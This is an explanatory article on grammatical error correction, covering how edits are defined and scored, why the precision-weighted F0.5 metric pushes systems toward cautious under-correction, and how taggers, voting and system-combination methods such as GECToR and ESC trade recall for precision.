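# Grammar correction tuned to a precision-weighted score, and why its sentences can read unnaturally

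## What does a grammar correction system do, and what is an edit?

Grammatical error correction (GEC) is the task of turning a sentence that contains errors into a corrected one. It is part of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers work mostly with text by second-language learners (exam scripts, university essays, posts to language-exchange sites), and usually see learners as the intended users. Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, also include native speakers who want clearer professional prose among the users. Google has built a GEC system into Docs and Gmail.

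*Grammatical Error Correction*, a long survey of the field by Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022), calls the name something of a misnomer, because systems also have to fix spelling, punctuation and word choice. It adds that the task has in practice come to mean whatever human annotators corrected in the datasets that researchers compete on. Some of those corrections are guesses about what the writer meant. A learner who writes "I like the ice cream" has made a mistake if they mean ice cream in general, but not if they are comparing two desserts. Most systems process one sentence at a time, which is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

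### From two sentences to a list of edits

Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, in their slides for *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction*, start from this learner sentence:

> He only can look at the TV in the night.

They pair it with this correction:

> He can only watch TV at night.

The learner's version is the source. A human correction that serves as the yardstick for scoring is a reference. An edit is one local change, consisting of a span of the source and the text that replaces it, and here five edits separate the source from the reference (∅ stands for nothing):

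| Span in the source | Replacement | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| only can | can only | word order |
| look at | watch | verb |
| the (before "TV") | ∅ | unnecessary article |
| in | at | preposition |
| the (before "night") | ∅ | unnecessary article |

A correction is then a set of edits. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, write it as a set E that turns the source S into a corrected sentence H. A program can apply only some of the edits. Five edits allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, from the untouched source to the full reference, and some of the sentences in between are no better than the source. For example, correcting "in the night" to "at night" takes two edits. Changing only the preposition gives "at the night", and deleting only the article gives "in night".

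The edits depend partly on how a person or program divides the differences between the two sentences into separate changes. The obvious method is to align the sentences using the fewest single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions. On the television sentence, this matches "at" with "only" and "the" with "watch", which gives edits no teacher would recognise. ERRANT, the toolkit that Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017) presented in the paper those slides are based on, uses an alignment that considers parts of speech and dictionary forms, allows for swapped words and merges neighbouring changes by rule. It then sorts each edit into one of 25 main categories. Compared with edits marked by human annotators, the alignment method scored 80 to 85% on F1, a measure of overlap, which is good but short of full agreement.

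How a correction is divided into edits matters because ERRANT treats two edits as the same only when both the span and the replacement match. A system that changes "have eating" to "has eaten" in one edit gets no match with an annotator who recorded "have" to "has" and "eating" to "eaten" separately, even though the results are identical. ERRANT addresses this by using the same tool to divide both the reference and the output into edits. The problem is worse in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so, as Qiu and colleagues point out, the choice of word boundaries determines what units an edit can cover.

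Most errors have more than one good correction. "I like kiss you" could become "I like kissing you" or "I like to kiss you". The most heavily used English test set, from a 2014 competition called CoNLL-2014, came with reference corrections by two trained annotators. Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues found in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* that the two produced the same corrected sentence in only 18.8% of cases. Researchers have since collected up to 18 references for each of its sentences, but many datasets have only one. A system can therefore make a good edit that appears in no reference.

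### Minimal edits and fluency edits

Some of that disagreement comes from annotators picking different words. Some of it comes from a different idea of what correcting is for. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017), in *JFLEG*, a dataset of learner sentences with four corrections each, illustrate the difference with one badly tangled sentence:

| Version | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Source | they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it. |
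| Minimal correction | They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it. |
| Fluent correction | They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it. |

A minimal edit is the smallest change that makes a sentence grammatical. The minimal correction here makes five such edits: it adds a capital letter, fixes the spelling of "create", inserts a missing article, and changes "such" to "so" and "drag" to "dragged". A fluency edit makes the sentence sound native. As a working rule, Napoles and colleagues counted an edit as minimal if it changed one or two words to fix an immediate error, and as fluency if it involved reordering, rewriting a clause or changing more than two words in a row.

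The minimal correction is grammatical but awkward. "So well" modifies "create", so the sentence describes how skillfully somebody creates an impression, when the learner almost certainly meant that the impression was good. English normally expresses that with an adjective before the noun. "Dragged" is the correct form after "are", but a person is dragged to a place, such as a shop, rather than dragged to buy something. A native writer would use "compelled".

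Someone who had made the minimal edits to the JFLEG sentence would have to undo one to reach the fluent correction. The minimal correction changes "such" to "so", which is the right repair next to "well", but the fluent correction keeps the learner's "such" and removes "well" instead. Bryant and colleagues' survey describes minimal corrections as a subset of fluent ones, which is true for many sentences but not this one. In their example, "I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience", the minimal correction inserts "to" and writes "parts of"; the fluent one makes both changes and also replaces "explain to you" with "tell you about".

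Sakaguchi and colleagues had annotators correct the CoNLL-2014 sentences under two sets of instructions. For minimal edits, annotators were told to make as few changes as possible to get a grammatical sentence, and they made about two per sentence. For fluency edits, they were told to make whatever changes would make the sentence look like a native speaker wrote it. Experts then made about four changes per sentence, and crowdworkers about seven.

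The boundary between minimal and fluency edits is still blurry. Even JFLEG, a dataset built for fluency, consists largely of small repairs. Its annotators were told to make sentences sound natural but also to be conservative. When Napoles and colleagues examined 100 of the corrections, they found at least one minimal edit in 69% and a fluency edit in only 25%. They judged 23% of the corrected sentences to be awkward. For most other GEC datasets, annotators are asked to make minimal corrections.

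### Naturalness, grammaticality and meaning

Naturalness, which most papers call fluency, is how much a whole sentence reads like something a competent native writer would write. There is no checklist for it, and it depends on the community and the setting. Sakaguchi and colleagues have in mind the standard written English of schools, business and journalism, and readers elsewhere might judge the same sentences differently.

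A sentence can be natural without being strictly grammatical. "I don't like this book, it's really boring" joins two complete sentences with a comma, which style guides forbid but native readers hardly notice. Sakaguchi and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, "Firstly, someone having any kind of disease belongs to his or her privacy." They class it as technically grammatical, but a native speaker would be unlikely to write it.

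A correction should also preserve the writer's meaning. One source sentence in JFLEG is "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly", which a human corrected to "First, an advertisement made me buy something unplanned." A neural system that Napoles and colleagues tested produced "First, please let me buy something bad", which is grammatical and reasonably natural but doesn't mean what the learner wrote. The system changed the meaning of 15 of the 100 sentences they inspected, even though its output was the best of the four systems by their other measures.

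A correction can do well on grammaticality, fluency or preserving meaning without doing well on the others, so some evaluators rate the three separately. *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (Östling, Gillholm and colleagues, 2023) did this for 192 Swedish learner sentences, on scales from 1 to 4. Granska, an older rule-based program, averaged 3.0 for grammaticality and 2.8 for fluency, while a neural translation system averaged 3.3 and 3.1. On meaning, Granska averaged 3.5 and the translation system 3.4, probably because Granska changes little and so has few chances to distort the meaning.

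### Three families of system

Edit-based systems leave the sentence in place and attach an instruction, or tag, to each word, such as keep, delete, replace, or add something after it. *GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known tagger that chooses from 5,000 such instructions. A tagger of this kind can correct "After many years he still dream to become a super hero" by adding a comma after "years", changing "dream" to "dreams", replacing "to" with "of" and "become" with "becoming", and keeping the rest.

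Sequence-to-sequence systems treat correction as translation from faulty English into good English. A neural network takes in the whole source sentence and generates a new sentence word by word, choosing each word based on the source and the words it has already generated. A separate tool then has to identify the edits.

Large language models also write word by word, but they already have a general command of the language, and a developer either fine-tunes them on corrected sentences or only prompts them. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) gave seven models a plain request to fix grammar and spelling. All seven, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, over-corrected, changing wording that was already acceptable. With a much more detailed prompt, Gemini 3.1-Pro came within 0.38 points of the best fine-tuned single model on F0.5, the field's usual edit-based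 score. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) had described that fine-tuned model in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*.

A system that can rewrite freely may still rarely do so. The four systems in the JFLEG study all used some form of machine translation, so all of them could in principle have recast a clause. But on the 100 sentences that Napoles and colleagues inspected, the highest number of fluency corrections by any system was five, and two of the others made one each. The human correctors made fluency edits in nearly 30% of the sentences that needed correction. Current language models tend to rewrite too freely, and much of the recent research on them tries to prevent this.

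### A list of good edits and a good sentence

Researchers usually judge a system by its edits, whichever family it belongs to, but correct edits can still leave a sentence unnatural. Sakaguchi and colleagues give the example "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." A single edit, "shorten" to "shortened", fixes the only verb error, but a native speaker still wouldn't write the resulting sentence. The fluent version they give is "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us", and when they asked people to rank corrections, people tended to favour the fluent kind.

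A list of good edits may not add up to a good sentence. How much this matters probably depends on the writer. Östling and colleagues distinguish fixing individual errors from improving the text as a whole, and observe that the two are nearly the same for a proficient writer, whose text is good once the occasional slip is fixed. A weaker writer's sentence may have so many overlapping problems that it is hard to find any set of local changes that together produce a good text. A system free to rework the whole sentence may then have an easier job.

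## How does the F0.5 score reward caution?

Even when a system reworks whole sentences, researchers score its individual edits, usually with F0.5. An edit that doesn't match the reference lowers this score much more than an error the system leaves uncorrected, so a system tuned to raise F0.5 learns to leave out low-confidence edits.

### Counting matches

A scorer compares the system's edits with those in the reference. An edit that appears in both is a true positive (TP), one that only the system made is a false positive (FP), and one that only the reference contains is a false negative (FN). If the system tries to fix a real error but words the fix differently from the reference, the scorer counts both an FP and an FN.

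In *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014) score a hypothetical system on a learner sentence that begins "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits". The reference makes three edits: "a doubt" becomes "doubt", "system" becomes "systems" and "has" becomes "have". The system makes only the first edit, which gives one true positive (TP), no false positives (FP) and two false negatives (FN). Precision, the share of the system's edits that match the reference, is TP/(TP + FP) = 1. Recall, the share of the reference's edits that the system made, is TP/(TP + FN) = 1/3. F0.5 combines the two into 5/7, or about 0.71, even though the system missed two of the three errors.

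To count matches, the scorer needs a list of the system's edits, but many systems output only a sentence. In *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Dahlmeier and Ng (2012) found that an earlier competition's scorer had rejected correct answers because it divided them into edits differently from the annotator. For example, the scorer extracted an inserted "a" where the annotator had recorded replacing "word" with "a word". They introduced a tool called M2 (short for MaxMatch) to address this problem.

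M2 finds all the shortest ways of turning the source into the output by inserting, deleting and substituting words. It can also merge neighbouring changes into longer edits, which may include up to two unchanged words. It then picks the list of edits that has the most edits in common with the reference. For the best system in that earlier competition, M2 found 155 valid edits where the old scorer had found 141. When a sentence has several references, M2 scores the output against each of them and keeps the best result.

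ERRANT, described in the previous section, uses its own rules to divide the output into edits before comparing them with the reference. Bryant and colleagues, who introduced it, found that M2 gave the same outputs slightly higher scores, partly because M2's search can also hide mistakes. If a system wrongly changes "is a cat" to "are a cats", ERRANT counts two false positives, but M2 merges them into one. The winner of CoNLL-2014 scored 37.33 with M2 and 34.01 with ERRANT (papers give F0.5 as either a percentage or a fraction). ERRANT has since become the de facto standard, according to Qiu and colleagues. By convention, though, researchers still use M2 for the CoNLL-2014 test set and ERRANT for the test set of a later competition, BEA-2019, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

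### Why a spurious edit costs four times as much

The general formula, where P is precision and R is recall, is:

> Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. With β = 1 they matter equally, and the score is called F1. With β = 0.5, precision gets twice the weight of recall, in the usual description. It is easier to see what this means after replacing P and R with the counts:

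> F0.5 = 1.25 TP / (1.25 TP + FP + 0.25 FN)

A false positive adds 1 to the denominator, and a false negative adds 0.25, which is β squared. A spurious edit therefore counts four times as much as a missed one. In F1, which equals 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN), they count equally.

Here are four possible outputs for the "no a doubt" sentence:

| Edits the system makes | TP | FP | FN | F0.5 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
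| "a doubt" only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| "a doubt", plus "many" to "numerous" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Two of the three reference edits | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| All three, plus "many" to "numerous" | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Fixing every error but making one unnecessary change scores higher under F1 than leaving one error in and making no unnecessary changes. F0.5 reverses this ranking. Changing "many benefits" to "numerous benefits" produces good English, but it counts as a false correction because the annotator left "many" alone.

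However, a system that corrects no errors gets an F0.5 score of zero. One CoNLL-2014 entry, from the University of Franche-Comté, had by far the highest precision in the competition at 70%, but it found under 2% of the errors and its F0.5 was only 7.84.

### When one more edit is worth making

Suppose a system has already made some edits and is considering another. TP + FP is the number of edits it has made so far; call that m. TP + FN is the number of edits in the reference; call that n. The formula then becomes:

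> Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / (m + β² × n)

The extra edit always adds 1 to m. It adds 1 to TP only if it matches the reference, which happens with some probability p. On average, then, the numerator grows by (1 + β²) × p while the denominator grows by exactly 1. Adding to the top and bottom of a fraction raises it only if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction was to begin with. So the edit raises the expected score only if:

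> p > F / (1 + β²)

An edit is worth making under F0.5 if its chance of matching the reference is at least 0.8 times the current score. Under F1, the chance only needs to be half the score. At a score of 0.70, the threshold is 56% under F0.5 and 35% under F1.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 reference edits and a system makes 650 edits, 504 of which match. Its F0.5 is 0.70 and its F1 is 0.61. If the system makes 100 more edits, each with a 45% chance of matching, it fixes on average another 45 errors exactly as the annotator did. Its F1 rises to 0.63, but its F0.5 drops to 0.69. A developer optimising F0.5 should therefore have the system discard all 100.

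The minimum chance of matching that makes an edit worthwhile also rises as the system improves. For the CoNLL-2014 winner, with an F0.5 of about 0.37, it was about 30%. Once a system's F0.5 passes 0.625, the minimum is above 50%, so the system should discard some edits that are more likely than not to match. Under F1, the minimum can't exceed 50%.

The rule is exact when there is a single reference and edits are considered one at a time. With several references it is approximate, because an extra edit can change which reference the scorer uses, and therefore change n. Many developers give their systems a cut-off like this, though they usually find it by trial and error rather than from the formula.

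### Why the field settled on 0.5

M2 originally reported F1, as did the 2013 CoNLL competition. The organisers switched to F0.5 in 2014. Ng and colleagues explain that users will accept a grammar checker only if its corrections are highly accurate, and that a wrong correction is worse than a missing one. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024) also mentions that wrong feedback harms language learners. These are sensible reasons for favouring precision, but they don't show that β should be 0.5 rather than, say, 0.7 or 0.3.

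Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Gillian (2015), in *Human Evaluation of Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, pointed out that the organisers had justified the change by intuition alone, and tested it against human judgement. They took the outputs of twelve CoNLL-2014 systems and added the uncorrected source as a thirteenth. Eight native English speakers with backgrounds in linguistics ranked up to five different versions of a sentence at a time, from best to worst, and decided for themselves what "better" meant. From 2,319 such rankings the researchers worked out an overall order of the systems. They then checked how well M2 reproduced that order at different values of β, using Spearman's ρ, a measure of agreement between rankings that is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated:

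| β | Agreement with the human ranking (ρ) |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 |
| 0.25 | 0.720 |
| 0.18 | 0.758 |
| 0.1 | 0.670 |

So lowering β from 1.0 to 0.5 brought the score closer to what people preferred, and favouring precision even more would have brought it closer still. At β = 0.18, a spurious edit counts about 31 times as much as a missed one. Grundkiewicz and colleagues recommended a β between 0.2 and 0.3.

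I would expect this result to depend heavily on the systems people were judging.

 

Eleven of the twelve systems had a precision of 42% or less, so most of their edits matched nothing in the references. The exception was the Franche-Comté system, which changed almost nothing. The judges ranked two systems below the uncorrected text. A system that makes few corrections looks good when most corrections are doubtful, and the judges ranked the Franche-Comté system sixth, although it came tenth by F0.5.

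The exact figure of 0.18 is also uncertain. It is the best of several values tried on a single ranking of thirteen entries, and the judges agreed only weakly (0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the same year, a second team had people rank outputs from the same competition. *Automatic Metric Validation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) compared M2 at β = 0.5 with both sets of rankings and found a correlation of 0.40 with those from Grundkiewicz and colleagues and 0.70 with those from the second team. Kobayashi and colleagues found that most metrics match human judgments less well for modern neural systems than for the systems of 2014. The 2015 study is decent evidence that people preferred cautious systems when systems were bad, but much weaker evidence about what β should be today.

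### Good edits that no reference contains

The scorer counts an edit that matches no reference as a false positive, even though it may be a good edit that no annotator made.

Human correctors have this problem too. When Ng and colleagues scored their two professional annotators against each other, one got an F0.5 of 45.36 and the other 38.54. Only about half of the better-scoring annotator's edits matched the other's. The organisers also let teams propose alternative answers after the competition, which the original annotators then accepted or rejected. Adding the accepted answers raised every team's score and moved the joint entry from Columbia and Illinois ahead of the University of Cambridge into first place. Cambridge had led by 37.33 to 36.79, but the joint entry now led by 45.57 to 43.55. Only three teams had submitted alternatives, including these two.

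Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, estimated how many different corrections a set of references would need to cover. They collected crowdworkers' corrections of 52 sentences from the CoNLL-2014 test set, each 15 words or fewer, and told the workers to correct only where necessary and not to improve the style. From how often each correction appeared, they estimated how many more they would find if they kept asking, using a statistical method designed to estimate how many variants of a gene exist. The average was about 1,351 different corrections per sentence, of which only one or two had a 10% or greater chance of being any given person's choice. Other annotators judged even the rarest corrections valid 78% of the time.

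They then simulated a perfect system, which always produces a valid correction and chooses among the valid options as people do. Its F0.5 against two references was 0.42, lower than two real, imperfect systems had already scored. Adding references helps only slowly. Even with 20 per sentence, the perfect system's output would exactly match one of them only about half the time.

### How missing references teach a system to leave errors alone

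In the threshold rule, p is the chance that an edit matches a reference, which can be far lower than the chance that it is correct. Suppose an edit is certain to be correct, but the references contain its wording only half the time, so p is 0.5. At an F0.5 of 0.70 the threshold is 0.56, so the system scores better on average by leaving the error in.

Choshen and Abend reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which a system gets a reward whenever its version of a phrase appears in a reference. Leaving the phrase alone earns the reward only if the phrase was already correct, and changing it earns the reward only if the correction is valid and the references include it. Suppose the system estimates an 80% chance that the phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of finding a valid correction, which the references include 30% of the time. Correcting the phrase then earns the reward with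 probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while leaving it alone earns the reward with probability 0.20. A score that penalises wrong edits more heavily, such as F0.5, favours leaving the phrase alone even more.

The incentive to be cautious is strongest where there are many ways to fix an error. A wrong plural usually has one obvious correction, but a badly chosen verb might have ten. Choshen and Abend found this pattern in the CoNLL-2014 systems. On average, the systems made fewer edits of every type than the human annotators did. The gap was smallest for types such as noun plurals, articles and capitalisation, and largest for the choice of verbs, nouns and prepositions. The overall gap was large. One annotator changed six words in 36 of the sentences, while no system did so in more than five sentences.

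One of their examples is "This is especially to people who are overseas." The two annotators added the missing adjective, writing "especially true for people" and "especially relevant to people", but no system did. Three systems changed "to" to "for", which makes the sentence hard to fault on grammar but still unnatural. Most of the others left the sentence unchanged.

Under-correction alone doesn't prove that the score is the cause, since choosing the right verb is also harder than fixing a plural. To separate the two explanations, Choshen and Abend took 100 candidate corrections per sentence from one existing system and picked whichever scored highest against the references. As they increased the number of references from one to ten, the candidates they picked changed more words. The system's ability stayed the same, so having too few references must have prevented some corrections it could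 already produce from being picked. They only simulated tuning, though, and didn't retrain a system with more references.

In their other 2018 paper, Choshen and Abend tested M2 on text whose quality they controlled. They applied varying numbers of human annotators' edits to create more and less fully corrected versions of the test set, and used eight other people's corrections as references. M2's ranking of these versions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how fully corrected they were. M2 did considerably better at comparing two versions of the same sentence.

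This also complicates the 2015 finding that people prefer precision. If every system in a study under-corrects, ranking them can't show whether the metric favours under-correction. Östling and colleagues suspect that systems and metrics have reinforced each other, with developers building cautious systems to suit the metrics and researchers then validating new metrics on the output of cautious systems. This would have mattered less when no system could rewrite a sentence well.

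### How many "false" edits are actually wrong?

Language models can rewrite well, so their edits may often be good even when they don't match the reference. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model they had fine-tuned on corrected learner writing. They collected 1,730 cases in which its correction differed from the reference. Two other language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether the reference was better, GPT-4o's correction was better, or both were equally valid. The two judges agreed in 64.34% of cases, and their shared verdict was final. Two experienced annotators of grammar corrections decided the rest, without knowing which system had produced the correction.

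| Verdict | Share of the 1,730 cases |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's correction better | 35.61% |
| Both equally valid | 38.15% |
| Reference better | 26.24% |

In 73.76% of cases, the correction was at least as good as the reference, but the scorer gave it no credit where the two differed. The remaining 26.24% aren't necessarily errors, because a correction can be worse than the reference and still be acceptable.

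There is some reason to doubt the size of the first row, because most of it comes from the model judges. Both models preferred GPT-4o's version in 30.87% of all cases, and the human judges added less than 5%. In the disputed cases, the people called about two thirds a tie and otherwise chose the reference somewhat more often than GPT-4o. More ties are to be expected there, since these were presumably the closer calls, but language models may also favor one another's phrasing. Labib and colleagues report that the models' verdicts agreed with human experts' 82% of the time. The evidence that GPT-4o often beats the reference therefore comes mainly from other language models. The human judgments also give more support to the claim that most of its unmatched corrections are acceptable.

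## How are systems tuned to choose edits one at a time?

F0.5 is calculated by counting matches across a whole test set. Because the count changes in jumps, ordinary training methods can't optimize the score directly. Most developers train a system to imitate human corrections and then use F0.5 to decide which of its edits to keep.

### A label for every word

GECToR, the tagger from the first section, has 5,000 labels. One keeps a word, one deletes it, 3,802 replace it with a particular word, and 1,167 add a particular word after it. The other 29 carry out grammatical operations such as making a noun plural, changing the form of a verb or joining two words with a hyphen. Omelianchuk and colleagues found that these labels cover 98.1% of the errors in CoNLL-2014. But *An Extended Sequence Tagging Vocabulary for Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) points out that GECToR can fix a misspelling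 only if it has a label for the correct word.

GECToR's neural network processes the whole sentence and gives each word a probability for every label. A separate output estimates the probability that the word contains an error. Unlike a sequence-to-sequence system, GECToR then picks all the labels at once, so each choice depends on the source sentence but not on the labels it picks for the other words. Working in parallel makes it fast. In one test, five passes took 0.40 seconds, while a translation system on its most thorough setting took 4.35 seconds.

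One pass is often not enough, because some corrections depend on others and each word can receive only one label at a time. GECToR therefore applies its labels and runs again on the result. Omelianchuk and colleagues give this example:

| Pass | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Source | A ten years old boy go school |
| 1 | A ten-years old boy goes school |
| 2 | A ten-year-old boy goes to school |
| 3 | A ten-year-old boy goes to school. |

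The word "go" needs a new ending and a "to" after it, and the system makes one change in each of two passes.

Later passes can take earlier edits into account, but the first pass makes most of the corrections. On the CoNLL-2014 test set, GECToR made 787 corrections in the first pass, 147 in the second, 22 in the third and 2 in the fourth, and F0.5 rose from 61.5 to 64.0. *Type-Driven Multi-Turn Corrections for Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) notes that developers train GECToR to correct everything in one pass but run it in several. From the second pass on, it works on sentences it has already partly corrected.

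### Two settings that hold edits back

GECToR's training objective rewards predicting the same labels as the human corrections imply. Nothing in it makes a spurious edit four times as costly as a missed one. The preference for precision comes from two numbers that Omelianchuk and colleagues set after training:

- A confidence bias adds a fixed bonus to the probability of the "keep" label, so any other label has to win by at least that margin.
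- A minimum error probability applies to the whole sentence. If the error detector's estimate is below it, GECToR leaves the sentence alone.

The GECToR researchers chose the values by testing random settings on the BEA-2019 development set, a collection of sentences set aside for tuning. The best single version of GECToR used a bonus of 0.35 and a minimum of 0.66.

The trained network is the same before and after this step, so the comparison isolates the effect of the tuning. The F1 column is computed from the published precision and recall:

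| Test data | Settings | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEA-2019 development | off | 52.6 | 43.0 | 50.3 | 47.3 |
| BEA-2019 development | on | 66.0 | 33.8 | 55.5 | 44.7 |
| CoNLL-2014 test | off | 66.7 | 49.9 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| CoNLL-2014 test | on | 77.5 | 40.2 | 65.3 | 52.9 |

F0.5 goes up and F1 goes down on both datasets. The threshold rule from the previous section explains why. On the development set, for every 100 edits in the reference, GECToR made about 82 edits with the settings off and 51 with them on. Of the 31 edits that disappeared, about 9 matched the reference, or 30%. At these scores, an edit needs at least a 40% chance of matching to be worth making under F0.5 but only about 24% under F1, so dropping edits that match 30% of the time raises F0.5 and lowers F1.

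### Voting on edits

Developers can get a higher score by combining several models. The original GECToR ensemble averages the models' label probabilities, which works only if the models share a list of labels. Tarnavskyi, Chernodub and Omelianchuk (2022), in *Ensembling and Knowledge Distilling of Large Sequence Taggers for Grammatical Error Correction*, had the models vote on finished edits instead, so that any set of systems can take part:

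1. Each model corrects the sentence separately.
2. A program extracts the edits from each corrected sentence.
3. It counts how many models made each edit.
4. It applies the edits that have at least a minimum number of votes and discards the rest.

The minimum works like GECToR's settings. With four taggers, Tarnavskyi and colleagues got these results on the BEA-2019 development set (F1 is again computed from their figures):

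| Minimum votes | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.21 | 41.68 | 40.50 | 40.9 |
| 2 | 55.02 | 43.14 | 52.15 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 64.48 | 37.49 | 56.36 | 47.4 |
| 4 | 71.71 | 27.89 | 54.57 | 40.2 |

Accepting every edit gives worse results on all four measures than requiring two votes. Grammarly's *Experimenting with GECToR* (2022), a summary by the company whose researchers developed the tagger, explains that when one vote is enough, no majority settles conflicts between edits, so the result can be incoherent. From two votes upwards, each extra vote raises precision and lowers recall. Two votes give the best F1, and three give the best F0.5. Based on what they call a limited analysis, Tarnavskyi and colleagues suggest setting the minimum at one less than the number of models. Their best ensemble, of three models, had an F0.5 of 76.05 on the BEA-2019 test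 set, with a precision of 84.44 and a recall of 54.42.

When choosing which models to combine by averaging, they picked a group with an F0.5 of 50.66 over the group with the best F0.5 at that stage (51.99), because the lower-scoring group had higher recall, which they could trade for precision later.

Voting, like a shortage of references, works against corrections that can be worded in many ways. If the learner has chosen the wrong verb and there are four good replacements, each of the four models may pick a different one. Each edit then gets only one vote, and the learner's verb stays, even though every model fixed the error well. Goto and colleagues apply the same kind of vote to several outputs from one language model.

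### Scoring an edit by its type and its proposers

A plain vote counts every model equally, although one may be good at articles and another at spelling. ESC (short for Edit-based System Combination) learns how far to trust each system on each type of error. Qorib, Na and Ng (2022), in *Frustratingly Easy System Combination for Grammatical Error Correction*, describe a procedure with five steps:

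1. Run all the systems and pool their edits.
2. Use ERRANT to assign each edit one of 54 types, such as a missing determiner or a replaced noun.
3. Describe the edit by its type and by which systems proposed it.
4. Estimate the probability that the edit is correct, using logistic regression. This adds up one learned weight for each system that proposed the edit, plus a constant, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.
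5. Discard edits below 0.5, sort the rest from most to least probable, and accept them in that order, skipping any that conflict with one already accepted.

Two edits conflict if they insert different words at the same place or replace overlapping spans. For example, one system might replace two words with "eaten" while another replaces only the first with "ate".

With six systems, ESC has 6 × 54 = 324 weights and one constant. Qorib and colleagues fitted them on the BEA-2019 development set, where the references show which edits match, and used F0.5 to decide when to stop training. Fitting takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

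ESC scores each edit "without the information of surrounding edits or context words", and it doesn't use the wording of the edit either. If the same two systems replace a preposition with "at" in one sentence and with "on" in another, both edits get the same probability.

Qorib and colleagues illustrate the advantage of this with a learner sentence that begins "However, the adults they can practise it as well". One of three systems changed "practise" to "do". MEMT, an older combination method, kept the change. It uses a language model to score word sequences, and "they can do it" is a common one. ESC dropped the change because only one system had proposed it. The annotator had changed nothing in the reference, so ESC's output matched it and got full credit. But the sentence still contains "the adults they can", which a native writer would not write.

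The usual default cut-off for this kind of classifier, 0.5, suits F0.5 well. ESC scored 63.09 on the development set, and the threshold rule sets the cut-off at 0.8 times 0.6309, or about 0.50. Under F1, the rule would set it not much above 0.25.

### How much of the lead comes from caution?

Qorib and colleagues combined six systems. The strongest by F0.5 was T5-Large, a sequence-to-sequence system. On the BEA-2019 test set, ESC beat it by 7.2 points. Recomputing the scores from the published precision and recall shows how much this lead depends on β. F2, in the last column, is the same formula with β = 2, so a missed error counts four times as much as a spurious edit:

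| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-Large | 74.30 | 66.75 | 72.66 | 70.3 | 68.1 |
| ESC | 86.65 | 60.91 | 79.90 | 71.5 | 64.8 |

The lead shrinks to about 1.2 points under F1, and under F2 T5-Large is ahead by 3.4.

For every 100 edits in the reference, T5-Large makes about 90, of which 23 don't match. ESC makes about 70, of which 9 don't match. ESC therefore makes about 6 fewer matching edits and 14 fewer that don't match, a trade many users would probably be happy with. ESC also scores higher when both kinds of mistake count equally, so it isn't just equivalent to T5-Large with fewer edits. The comparison under F1 and F2 is somewhat unfair to ESC, because a lower cut-off would have let more edits through and raised its recall.

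When the systems are very similar, the picture is less favourable. Qorib and colleagues also combined four translation models with the same architecture and, separately, three versions of GECToR. They compared ESC with averaging the models' probabilities:

| Systems combined | Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four translation models | averaging | 69.88 | 59.71 | 67.57 | 64.4 |
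| Four translation models | ESC | 75.86 | 52.63 | 69.70 | 62.1 |
| Three GECToR models | averaging | 78.90 | 58.20 | 73.60 | 67.0 |
| Three GECToR models | ESC | 84.67 | 51.50 | 75.01 | 64.0 |

In both comparisons, ESC scores highest on F0.5, which rewards cautious editing, but not on F1. Under F1 it does slightly worse than even the best single model in each group, at 64.0 for the translation models and 64.3 for GECToR. Systems built in different ways make different mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence that an edit is right.

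### Building the score into the choice

ESC estimates whether each edit is correct and uses F0.5 only to decide when to stop training. Other methods maximise the score directly. In *Learning to combine Grammatical Error Corrections*, Kantor, Katz and colleagues (2019) take two systems and divide their edits into those proposed by only the first, by only the second, and by both. For each group and error type, they count matches on a development set. An optimiser then selects which combinations of group and type to keep to maximise Fβ, for whatever β the developer chooses.

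Kantor and colleagues applied this method to Grammarly's product and a translation system. For replacements that fit no specific category, 67% of the edits that both systems proposed were correct, compared with 17% and 28% of the edits that only one system proposed. The optimiser kept the shared edits and dropped the others. For missing punctuation, it kept the shared edits and those that only one system proposed. When two of the remaining edits overlap, the program picks one arbitrarily.

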